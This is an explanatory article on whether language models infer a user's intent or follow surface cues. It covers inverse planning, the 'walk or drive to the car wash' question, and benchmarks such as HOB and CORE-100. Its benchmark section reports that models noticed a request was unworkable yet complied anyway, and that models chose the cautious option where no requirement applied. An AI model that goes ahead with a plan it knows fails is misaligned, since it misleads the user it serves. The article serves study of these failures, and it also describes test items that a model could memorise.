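# Can Language Models Infer What an Agent Is Trying to Do?

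## What it means to infer an intent

Inferring an intent means working out what someone is trying to bring about from what they do, what they say and the situation they are in. People do this constantly, usually without noticing. A host shuts the window when a guest remarks that the room is cold, and passers-by who see a man patting his pockets in front of a locked door know he wants his keys. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to infer intent in almost every request, because users rarely spell out everything they want. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, and in much of it people explain what others were trying to do. A model can therefore give the right answer either by combining the facts of the case or because the wording of the question usually goes with that answer. Researchers run experiments to find out which of these happens,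 and when.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention opens with three uses of the word: intending to do something later, acting with some further aim, and doing a thing intentionally. Here, *intent* means the further aim, which is what an agent is trying to bring about by an action or an utterance. For example, the intent of a woman who fills a kettle is usually to make a hot drink. Researchers who study observed actors tend to call this a "goal".

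A *surface cue* is a feature of the wording or the scene that usually goes with a certain answer, whether or not it bears on the intent in a given case. For example, standing at a bus stop is a cue for wanting a bus. This cue is usually reliable, but in a downpour some of the people under the shelter only want to stay dry. Similarly, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a hundred metres away, the short distance is a cue for walking, but the car has to get there too.

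Many cues belong to people's knowledge of how familiar occasions go. In a restaurant people sit down, read a menu, order, eat, pay and leave, and anyone who knows this can tell why a diner with an empty plate is waving at the waiter. A stored sequence like this, common to a culture, is called a *script*. Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced scripts in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* for an early story-understanding program, to cover what they called "mundane situations". They handled novel situations separately, using general knowledge about plans.

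*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. When a man sees a colleague searching a drawer for the stapler that is on his own desk, and holds it up, he is attributing to her a desire (to have the stapler) and a false belief (that it is in the drawer). The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly and because they are used to make predictions. They thought purpose or intention was the state people attribute most widely. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) also includes intentions and goals in its definition, alongside beliefs and desires.

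### Running a plan backwards

Someone who is planning starts from a goal and picks actions. An observer has only the actions and must get back to the goal, which is why Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe the observer's task as planning in reverse. The tool for the reversal is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, how probable the observer considers each goal before seeing the agent act. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each candidate goal, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products, gives the *posterior* P(goal | actions), how probable each goal is once the observer has seen the actions.

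In an invented example, a woman leaves her office mid-morning, and an observer who knows the street thinks she wants either to get coffee (probability 0.7) or to post a letter (0.3). She then walks past the nearest café. The observer puts the likelihood of this at 0.1 if she wants coffee, since people who want coffee seldom walk past a café, and at 0.8 if she wants to post a letter, since only a few people with a letter to post stop on the way.

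| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of walking past | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Posting a letter | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

One short observation has turned the favourite into the outsider.

An observer who relies on the prior alone answers "coffee" every morning and is right 70% of the time, compared with 87% for the careful observer. On the mornings when she goes into the café (69% of them, on these numbers), both observers answer "coffee" and are right 91% of the time. They differ only on the mornings when she walks past, when the observer who relies on the prior is right less than a quarter of the time. A comparison that covered only the typical mornings, when she goes in, would therefore find no difference between them.

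In the café example the likelihoods are guesses. Baker and colleagues instead derived them from a theory of how agents plan. Their participants watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. In their model, each step takes a little effort until the dot arrives, and the dot favours the route that takes the least effort but doesn't always follow it. The probability of each step is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the negative of the expected effort of reaching the goal from there, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best step. A path close to the shortest route to goal A therefore has a higher likelihood under A than a path that wanders off.

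The full rule conditions on the environment, such as the maze, as well as the actions, which lets an observer interpret a new scene. If the café has a "closed" sign on the door, a coffee drinker will almost certainly walk past it. Raising that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, makes coffee the better guess again, at 0.72. The observer doesn't need to have seen this woman, this café or a similar case before. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used an earlier version of the rule to predict what an agent would do in novel situations or after the constraints on it changed.

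Words can change an inference about intent, just as a sign on a door can. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend who tends to get hungry around midnight and keeps chocolate on the top shelf of the pantry. Someone who has heard this can infer much more about what a figure stumbling about a dark kitchen is trying to do, even from a few glimpses.

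### Why behaviour never fixes the goal

The 0.1 in the café example depends on the assumption that the woman goes about getting coffee sensibly when she wants it. Suppose instead that she is so absent-minded that she walks past cafés eight times in ten even when she wants coffee. Then both likelihoods are 0.8, so seeing her walk past a café is uninformative, and the probability that she wants coffee stays at 0.7. The observer's conclusion therefore depends on an opinion of her competence, and the walk alone cannot show whether that opinion is correct.

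A milder form of the difficulty arises even with a perfectly competent agent. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, because an observer can always add intermediate stops to the supposed goal. A commuter who strays a block from the direct route home may have wanted to pass the post office, or may have had no reason for the detour. A preference for simplicity helps. Elaborate goals start with lower priors, so a hidden stop becomes the better explanation only if the detour is long or keeps recurring from different starting points. People seem to reason like this. In one of the maze experiments, 23 participants saw up to four paths by the same agent and then predicted its route from a new starting point. They expected a detour when the earlier paths had repeatedly bent through one spot for no visible reason. A model that weighed simplicity against fit in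 this way correlated with their ratings at 0.96.

Preferring simple explanations is not enough to infer an agent's intent when the observer is also unsure how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each state of the world, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. They assume the observer knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in every state, which is more than any real observer knows. Any pair with p(R) = π explains that behaviour perfectly, and such a pair exists for every reward function, because p can be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

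That planner is contrived, but the same problem also arises in a less artificial way. Suppose we start with a sensible pair (p, R), negate R, and replace p with a planner that does with any reward function what p did with its negative. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is identical. For example, someone who loves coffee and pursues it in the worst possible way acts exactly like someone who dislikes coffee and avoids it efficiently.

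One would like to dismiss these pairs as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured contrivance by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair, a standard formal version of Occam's razor. Given a reasonable programming language, the reversed pair is about as short as the original, and the pair with the planner that ignores goals is among the shortest of all. A realistic account of a human being is probably longer, they argue, since it has to record things like how much an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less over wine. (This last step is a conjecture with supporting arguments; the rest they prove.)

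Their poker example shows the problem without the formalism. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his manner that he must have the winning pair.

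People nonetheless often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these "normative assumptions", as they call them, cannot have come from observation alone. The normative assumption in inverse planning, as Ying and colleagues state it, is that agents keep their beliefs consistent with what they see and act efficiently on their desires.

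Ying and colleagues hold that judgements about intent have no ground truth, and they score their systems by how closely the ratings match those of human participants. An experimenter who programmed the agent knows its goal, but anyone inferring that goal from the agent's moves still needs assumptions about how the agent behaves. A language model that misreads an intent may therefore have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well from unusual assumptions about how people behave.

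### Pattern recognition and understanding

People who say that a language model "only recognises patterns" usually mean that it produces whatever answer most often accompanies similar wording. People who credit a model with understanding mean that it combines what the agent wants, knows and can do, and could do this in a case unlike any in its training. Both are claims about what happens inside the model. Premack and Woodruff had the same argument about a chimpanzee long before language models existed.

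Sarah, the chimpanzee, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man trying to get bananas that were out of his reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff could rule out that she was matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, because every scene contained all the same objects, but she might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had often reached and climbed for things herself. A harder set of problems did not entirely remove that possibility. One tape showed a shivering actor beside a heater that had gone out, and the photographs showed a paper wick that was unlit, burning or burnt out. Sarah made one error in twelve choices on problems of this sort, but she had spent years watching trainers do such chores. Premack and Woodruff thought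 that association and theory of mind coexist, and that animals rely on association in highly familiar situations and on theory of mind in novel ones. If so, success on familiar problems, however frequent, cannot show whether an animal or a program has anything besides associations.

The practical way to distinguish inferring an intent from following a surface cue is to find cases where the two suggest different answers and see which one the observer's answer matches. By this standard, an observer who says "letter" when the woman walks past the café and "coffee" when she goes in has inferred her intent, whatever happened in the observer's head. The standard does not consider consciousness, and it would count a very rich pattern recogniser as understanding if its answers matched the intent in enough such cases. Some will think that too generous, but the standard is not easy to meet. A contrarian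 who says "letter" every morning is also right when she walks past, so one surprising correct answer proves little, and the observer's answer has to change when the relevant facts change.

Cases that distinguish inferring a goal from applying a crude rule can be rare, as the maze experiments show. Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with a rule that takes the goal to be whatever object the dot last moved towards. Across 99 animations, the rule correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, and the best version of inverse planning at 0.97. The rule's clear failures all came from one group of trials, in which a wall stood between the dot and the goals. A gap in the wall offered a short cut to goal B, but the dot went round the wall. Its latest steps did not point to one goal over the other, so the rule rated A and B about equally likely. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B,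 evidently because a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

In a later study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) had participants watch a student look for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks. He walks past the Korean truck, goes round a building until he can see the other spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. People conclude that he most wanted food from the Mexican truck, which never appears. The study contrasted "model-based" inference, which works backwards from actions using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause them, with "cue-based" inference, which goes straight from a visible feature to a mental state, as in "you want something because you reach for it". Across 73 scenarios, the model-based account correlated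 with people's judgements of desire at 0.91, compared with 0.62 for a cue-based rule that used the direction of motion. For judgements of what the student had believed before he set out, the cue did about as well as the full model (0.77 against 0.78), so how well a cue works depends partly on which mental state people are asked to judge.

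## The car wash question: a short distance against an unstated requirement

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots "I want to wash my car", added that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post then drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

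The user in this question says they want to get their car washed, but doesn't mention that the car therefore has to be at the car wash. The model has to plan from a known intent, and the short distance is a surface cue that suggests walking. Inferring intent from behaviour takes the same knowledge. An observer who didn't realise that the car has to be there wouldn't understand why a neighbour drives 50 metres to a car wash.

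Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model through Opper, a company that connects its customers' software to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten times. Only five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 never chose it, and the remaining 15 varied from run to run.

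Most of the wrong answers gave the reason that walking such a short distance is quicker and saves fuel. A few came closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Some right answers had the wrong reasons. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose "drive" in four runs out of ten on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

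The data company Rapidata gave the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". That is better than 46 of the 53 models and about level with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. The forced choice doesn't show whether the other 28.5% were misled by the short distance, clicked carelessly or understood the question differently.

### What happens when the distance changes

A model that says "drive" may have worked out that the car must come along, or it may simply like driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to separate these by varying the distance. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because such models reveal the exact probability of every possible next word. After the question they appended "Final:" and compared how probable the model considered the two answers:

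s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking, a negative score favours driving, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. Li and colleagues computed the score for trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, each at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

Suppose the requirement governs the decision. The car has to be at the car wash whether that is 10 metres away or 10 kilometres, so the car wash score should stay below zero throughout, and the curve should be flat. Suppose instead that the requirement is only one more consideration, added to a habit of matching the means of transport to the distance. Then the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve and lie somewhat lower:

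s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ below zero

The results look like the second case. At 10 metres, for instance, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, which is still odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of walking. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so at 1 kilometre it still favoured walking to the car wash without the car. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the requirement lowered the score by 2.0 to 10.1 points on average. At 100 metres, six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question.

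The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving in all six wordings. But its car wash curve also fell with distance. It barely favoured walking for coffee at 10 metres, scoring only +0.9, so a modest effect from the requirement was enough to make it prefer driving. Li and colleagues conclude that it answers correctly because it has a weak preference for walking and makes the same kind of trade-off as the other models.

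This conclusion is stronger for the six failing models than for GPT-OSS-120B. A high correlation alone is weak evidence, since any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The gap between the curves isn't very constant either: for Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 points at 10 metres, against an average of 4.9. The stronger evidence against the six models is that their car wash curves start above zero and cross it, while GPT-OSS-120B's curve never crosses zero. An adviser who was 90% sure that the user needs to bring the car, but allowed a 10% chance that the user only wants to ask about prices, could also reasonably lean further towards driving as the distance grew, while recommending "drive" at every distance.

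Li and colleagues ran the same sweep for a petrol station and a tyre shop, with similar curves. At the tyre shop GPT-OSS-120B leaned slightly towards walking at 10 metres, which seems to support their reading. However, the user there has a flat tyre, and driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. (Li and colleagues themselves use it elsewhere as an example of an action whose precondition fails.)

Because the models had to answer straight after "Final:", the sweeps measure a model's immediate lean, before it has written any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18 prompts right this way, but in Wunderlich's test, where it gave a reason, it chose "drive" in only one run out of ten. The curves describe how the cue and the requirement combine in that first lean, and they may not hold for considered answers.

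Li and colleagues also blanked out parts of the question by replacing them with other text. Removing the distance moved every model towards driving, while removing the goal had smaller effects whose direction varied by model. The sizes of these effects depended a lot on the replacement text, so the researchers treat the results only as a rough indication that the distance influenced the models more than the goal did.

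The requirement can outweigh the cue. In another sweep, the cue was the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The curves again had similar shapes, but the requirement lowered them so much that five of six models answered correctly at every price.

### Five kinds of requirement

One question about a car wash cannot show how common the problem is. Li and colleagues therefore wrote HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts in which a tempting cue competes with an unstated requirement. The cue is that an option is near, quick, cheap or has a suitable-sounding name. They sorted the requirements into five families:

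- *Presence*: the object must be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- *Capability*: the means must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa on foot.
- *Validity*: some precondition must hold.
- *Scope*: the place must offer the service.
- *Procedure*: a step or an opening time must fit.

They asked 14 models each question ten times and had another language model grade the answers. On the 142 basic prompts in which a requirement applied, the models averaged 84.2% accuracy. They averaged 61.5% on presence requirements, compared with 82–93% on the other four families. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models, but scores varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.1%, GPT-5.4 at 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout at 29.4%. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue became weaker. So the trade-off in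 the distance sweeps also appears when models write out their answers.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found the same weakness with different questions. One asks whether to walk or drive to an agency across the street to return a rental car, and another asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on this category, tied for the lowest of the 20 categories. The category contains only five questions, so the exact figure means little, but the errors evidently don't depend on the words "car wash".

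Tang's explanation is that walking to a nearby place is nearly always sensible, and the models have seen this in millions of examples. That would explain why a short distance is a strong cue, but not why the need for an object to be present is harder to infer than, say, the need to check opening hours. A possible reason is that one object has two roles in these questions. "Walk or drive?" presents the car as transport, which makes it easy to overlook that the car is also the thing to be washed.

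HOB also includes 141 rewritten prompts in which the requirement no longer applies. In one, the user goes to the car wash to pick up a gift card, so walking is fine. Accuracy on these was lower for 11 of the 14 models, at 73.9% on average. This suggests that some models got the basic questions right just by favouring the more cautious option. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals by about ten words on average, and Li and colleagues don't think one can tell whether the missing requirement or the new wording caused the drop.

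### Pairs that differ in one fact

Their answer was CORE-100, a set of 100 *minimal pairs*. Each pair has two versions of a test item that differ in one small fact, which changes the right answer. The requirement applies in the "Active" version and not in the "Removed" version. In one pair, the user has to move a couch, which is too heavy to carry, in the Active version and a lamp in the Removed version.

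Li and colleagues started from 141 candidate pairs, drafted with the help of Claude, and showed each version to five trained raters. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. In the final set, the two versions of a pair differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word. The raters found some of the texts a little stilted, and Li and colleagues lowered the minimum naturalness rating from 4.0 to 3.0 out of 5 because no scenario that passed the other tests reached 4.0. They finalized the items before showing them to any model.

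Let the *safe* option be the one that satisfies the requirement (driving) and the *easy* option the one that the cue suggests (walking). Two numbers then describe a model:

- p_A is the probability that it chooses the safe option in the Active version, where this is right.
- p_R is the probability that it chooses the safe option in the Removed version, where this is wrong.

*Selectivity* is the difference between them:

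S = p_A − p_R

S is 1 for a model that always follows the requirement when it applies and ignores it when it doesn't, and 0 for a model whose answers don't depend on the requirement.

Ordinary accuracy on questions like the original car wash question is just p_A. Accuracy over both versions is the average of p_A and 1 − p_R. Subtracting the second from the first gives the amount by which the original questions flatter a model:

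p_A − ½(p_A + 1 − p_R) = ½(p_R − (1 − p_A))

p_R is how often the model applies a requirement that is absent, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is present. The original questions therefore overstate a model's ability whenever it makes the first error more often than the second.

For GPT-5.4, p_A is 0.92 and p_R is 0.31. Its accuracy is 92% on the Active versions but ½(0.92 + 0.69), or about 80%, over both versions, and its selectivity is 0.61. In the extreme case, a model always says "drive", so both of its probabilities are 1. It gets every Active question right and every Removed question wrong, which gives it 50% accuracy over both versions and zero selectivity. The contrarian in the café example, who says "letter" every morning, has the same problem.

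In July 2026, Li and colleagues gave ten models both versions of the 100 scenarios, seven times each, as a choice between A and B. The last column of the table gives p_A for the 16 pairs with presence requirements only.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| *Human raters* | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
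| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, so their scores on the Active questions overstated their performance by 4 to 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the Active questions because it never missed a requirement, but it usually chose the safe option in both versions of 19 scenarios and ranks fourth on selectivity.

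Still, every model in the table scores well above zero. Even Llama 4 Scout chose the safe option twice as often when the requirement applied as when it didn't. Li and colleagues found only one case, across all ten models, in which a model got the two answers backwards. The models do respond to the requirement when only a word or two has changed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model that scored above the human raters, and the difference is too small to mean much. The raters' score of 0.867 is also hard to interpret, because their ratings determined which pairs were included. If at least four of five raters must agree on each version, their selectivity must be at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on every pair. People who had no part in the selection would probably score lower. The uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all include the raters' score, so the evidence that a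 model is less selective than people is convincing only for the bottom six.

Selectivity also treats the two errors as equally bad, but they often aren't for a user. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel but still gets the card, while someone who walks to the car wash comes home with a dirty car. p_R therefore overstates the harm when used to judge advice, but it matters as much as p_A for judging whether a model has connected its answer to what the user wants.

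The car wash failure persists in these results. Pooled over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for presence requirements and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other four families, while p_R was similar for all five. All of GPT-5.4's errors on the Active questions were on presence items. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car and the shop was across the street, the models recommended driving an average of only 46% of the time.

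A language model can misgrade such pairs if it is told what they test. In CORE-100 a simple program reads the letter A or B, but many studies use a language model as the grader and give it this information. Li and colleagues tested the effect on 480 answers. When GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the program's in all 480 cases. When they also told it the requirement from the Active version, it still graded the Active answers correctly, but it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. The grader was applying a requirement that wasn't there, which is the error the pairs are meant to detect in the models being tested.

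### Noticing the requirement and ignoring it

Some models mention the requirement and recommend walking anyway, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Wunderlich's test. Wu, Xue and colleagues studied how often this happens in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that prompt a calculation. They counted an answer as correct if the model pointed out the problem and declined to make a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, did so in 8.8%.

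These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues built the set from requests that a strong model had already failed. The breakdown of the failures is more informative. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went ahead with the request in 44% of all cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after noticing a problem, but that figure leaves out the cases in which it noticed and refused. With those included, GLM-5.1 went ahead in about 56% of the cases where it noticed a problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17%.

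Wu and colleagues then went back to the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. They asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, and each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge in these cases. They may have lacked it in the cases where they never mentioned a problem, which Wu and colleagues didn't retest.

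### Which prompts help

If a model knows that a car wash needs a car, a better prompt might make it use this knowledge. Jo, who develops an interview coaching program, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 runs for each prompt. The model gave no correct answers to the bare question, or when told to act as an expert adviser. Accuracy rose to 85% when Jo added the STAR method, a formula for answering interview questions that covers the situation, task, action and result.

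The task step seems to be the one that mattered. In all 17 correct answers, Claude described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it described the task as getting the person there. A description of the user that mentioned the car was in the driveway, given without STAR, raised accuracy to only 30%. Combining STAR with the description raised it to 95%, and adding background about a recent road trip raised it to 100%.

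STAR's success did not carry over to a longer prompt. In March, Jo (2026) reported in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. (Jo didn't test the bare question on this model, so it is unclear how much STAR contributed.) But when the same four steps were placed inside the coaching program's full instructions, which run to more than 60 lines, accuracy was 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Those instructions include the line "Lead with specifics", which Jo argues made Claude answer before reasoning. One response from a separate trial began by recommending walking, went through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. However, the two prompts differ in many other ways, and Jo didn't test the line on its own.

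Both of Jo's studies used only the original question, to which the right answer is "drive", so a prompt that made Claude favour driving for every errand would have scored just as well. Wu and colleagues' test has the same limitation. They report that a short instruction to check feasibility first substantially raised the scores of two models, but every request in their set is impossible, so a model that simply judged every request impossible would also have improved.

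Li and colleagues tested prompts on both versions of each pair, with GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. The three main prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Selectivity clearly improved in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, where breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimated changes were slightly negative. Another prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was missing, made DeepSeek R1 much worse. Its p_R rose by 0.31, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its p_A hardly changed, so testing only the original type of question would not have revealed the decline.

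Instructing GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its score over all 500 HOB prompts from 65.8% to 74.8%, counting a prompt as solved only if all ten answers were right. On CORE-100, the same instruction left its p_A almost unchanged and raised p_R by 0.05. GPT-5.4 also improved on the HOB prompts without a requirement, so the instruction had not simply made it more cautious there, and HOB's lack of proper pairs does not seem to explain the disagreement between the two tests. Li and colleagues say they cannot attribute the disagreement to a single cause, since the tests also differ in answer format and grading. For Llama 4 Scout, the gain on HOB was misleading, because its overall score rose by 6.6 points while its score on the prompts with a requirement fell by 9.9.

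None of this refutes Jo's result. Li and colleagues didn't test STAR or use Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their prompt experiments, and Claude Opus 4.6 already had a perfect p_A, so no prompt could raise it. The prompt about breaking down the goal is the closest to STAR's task step, and its effects on the four models ranged from −0.06 to +0.04. STAR may still make a model more selective, but a question with only one version can't show whether it does.

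Stating the requirement worked more reliably. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was too heavy to carry, all ten models reached at least 95% on the Active versions. The gain over adding an irrelevant clause of the same length was 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. But a user who has to state the requirement has already made the inference that the question is meant to test.

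### Is it a fair question?

The most common complaint is that the question doesn't give enough information. It leaves out where the car is. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* argues that it is no surprise if a model misunderstands an intentionally murky question. This has some support, since 28.5% of people chose "walk". A model could ask what the user means, though Chris Hay, an IBM scientist quoted in the article, thinks this "would get annoying really quickly".

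But missing information cannot be the main explanation. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the car was in the driveway and the user at home, and the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs. The distance sweeps also make it unlikely that models assume the car is already at the car wash. There would then be no car to drive at any distance, yet all six failing models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In CORE-100, where at least four of five raters had to agree on each answer, models missed more than a quarter of the presence requirements.

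Hay also says that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, meaning that they answer without first working through the problem at length. Wunderlich's results partly support this. In ten runs per model, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times and the non-reasoning version never. However, Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never, while the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before answering, got 57.8% on HOB's presence questions. Tang found that extended thinking added about 3 percentage points over the whole set of 100 questions for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so its effect on selectivity is unknown.

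Another worry is *contamination*, the presence of test items or close relatives of them in a model's training data. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says that the car wash question no longer works because "It's been learned". A newer model may therefore answer correctly because it has memorised the online discussion. Pairs give some protection against this. A model that has merely memorised "car wash, so drive" will also recommend driving to buy the gift card, so its p_R will rise along with its p_A. If a model has instead learned from the discussion to check what the errand requires, it will do well on both versions, and its results should not be discounted.

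Danilevsky's claim was too sweeping in any case. Opper has since let users poll groups of models. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll that includes GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 of 35 models chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive". In another Opper poll with the same title, 36 of 50 models chose "walk" and 13 chose "drive".

Newer and stronger models do better, though not consistently. In Opper's *I need to wash my car*, which collected one answer from each model, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended driving and Grok 4.3 recommended walking. Claude Fable 5 called the question "a fun little logic trap", so it may well have recognised it. GPT-5.5 added, unprompted, the other half of the pair: walking would make sense if the user only wanted to check prices or buy supplies. Yet GPT-5.5 recommended walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a separate poll that worded the question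 slightly differently and reversed the order of the two options. Single answers like these are not enough to establish how selective the newer models are. Nor are the CORE-100 results, because Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in July 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had been out since April.

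## Familiar scripts, foreign scripts and broken scripts

The models that recommended walking to the car wash treated it like any other short trip. Schank and Abelson met a similar problem in the 1970s, when they tried to make computers understand stories. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they concede that nobody can write a script for every possible story. The first time the police stop a driver for speeding, the driver has no script for it but copes anyway. Schank and Abelson argue that people can fall back on their general knowledge about plans, "the mechanisms that underlie scripts".

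### What a script explains and what takes a plan

Their group at Yale built a program for each kind of knowledge. SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, matched a story to a stored script. PAM, the Plan Applier Mechanism, looked for the characters' goals and plans.

In one of SAM's stories, John orders a hot dog in a restaurant, but the waiter says they have none. He asks for a hamburger instead, it arrives burnt, and he leaves. SAM could answer that John had probably sat down, which the story never mentions, and that he didn't pay, because the burnt hamburger had made him angry. People are seldom conscious of the actions in a script, as Lehnert observed in *WHAT MAKES SAM RUN?*, so such answers seem trivial to them.

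Suppose John wants his supervisor's job, invites the supervisor to the restaurant and brings some arsenic. The script still covers the table, the menu and the bill, but it doesn't account for the arsenic. Schank's *USING KNOWLEDGE TO UNDERSTAND* uses the arsenic, without the restaurant, as an example of a story that needs plans. John wants power, somebody else holds the position, and the general ways of getting something from its holder include asking, bargaining, threatening and overpowering. The same reasoning would work if John wanted to be king, so neither goal needs its own script.

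Plans have the opposite weakness. Hunger explains why John wants food, but not why he waits for someone to bring a menu or why he pays after eating. A reader who is told "John went into a restaurant" can't infer the bill by working out each step from John's goals. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, says that inferring this chain "bit by bit is impossible, which makes scripts necessary".

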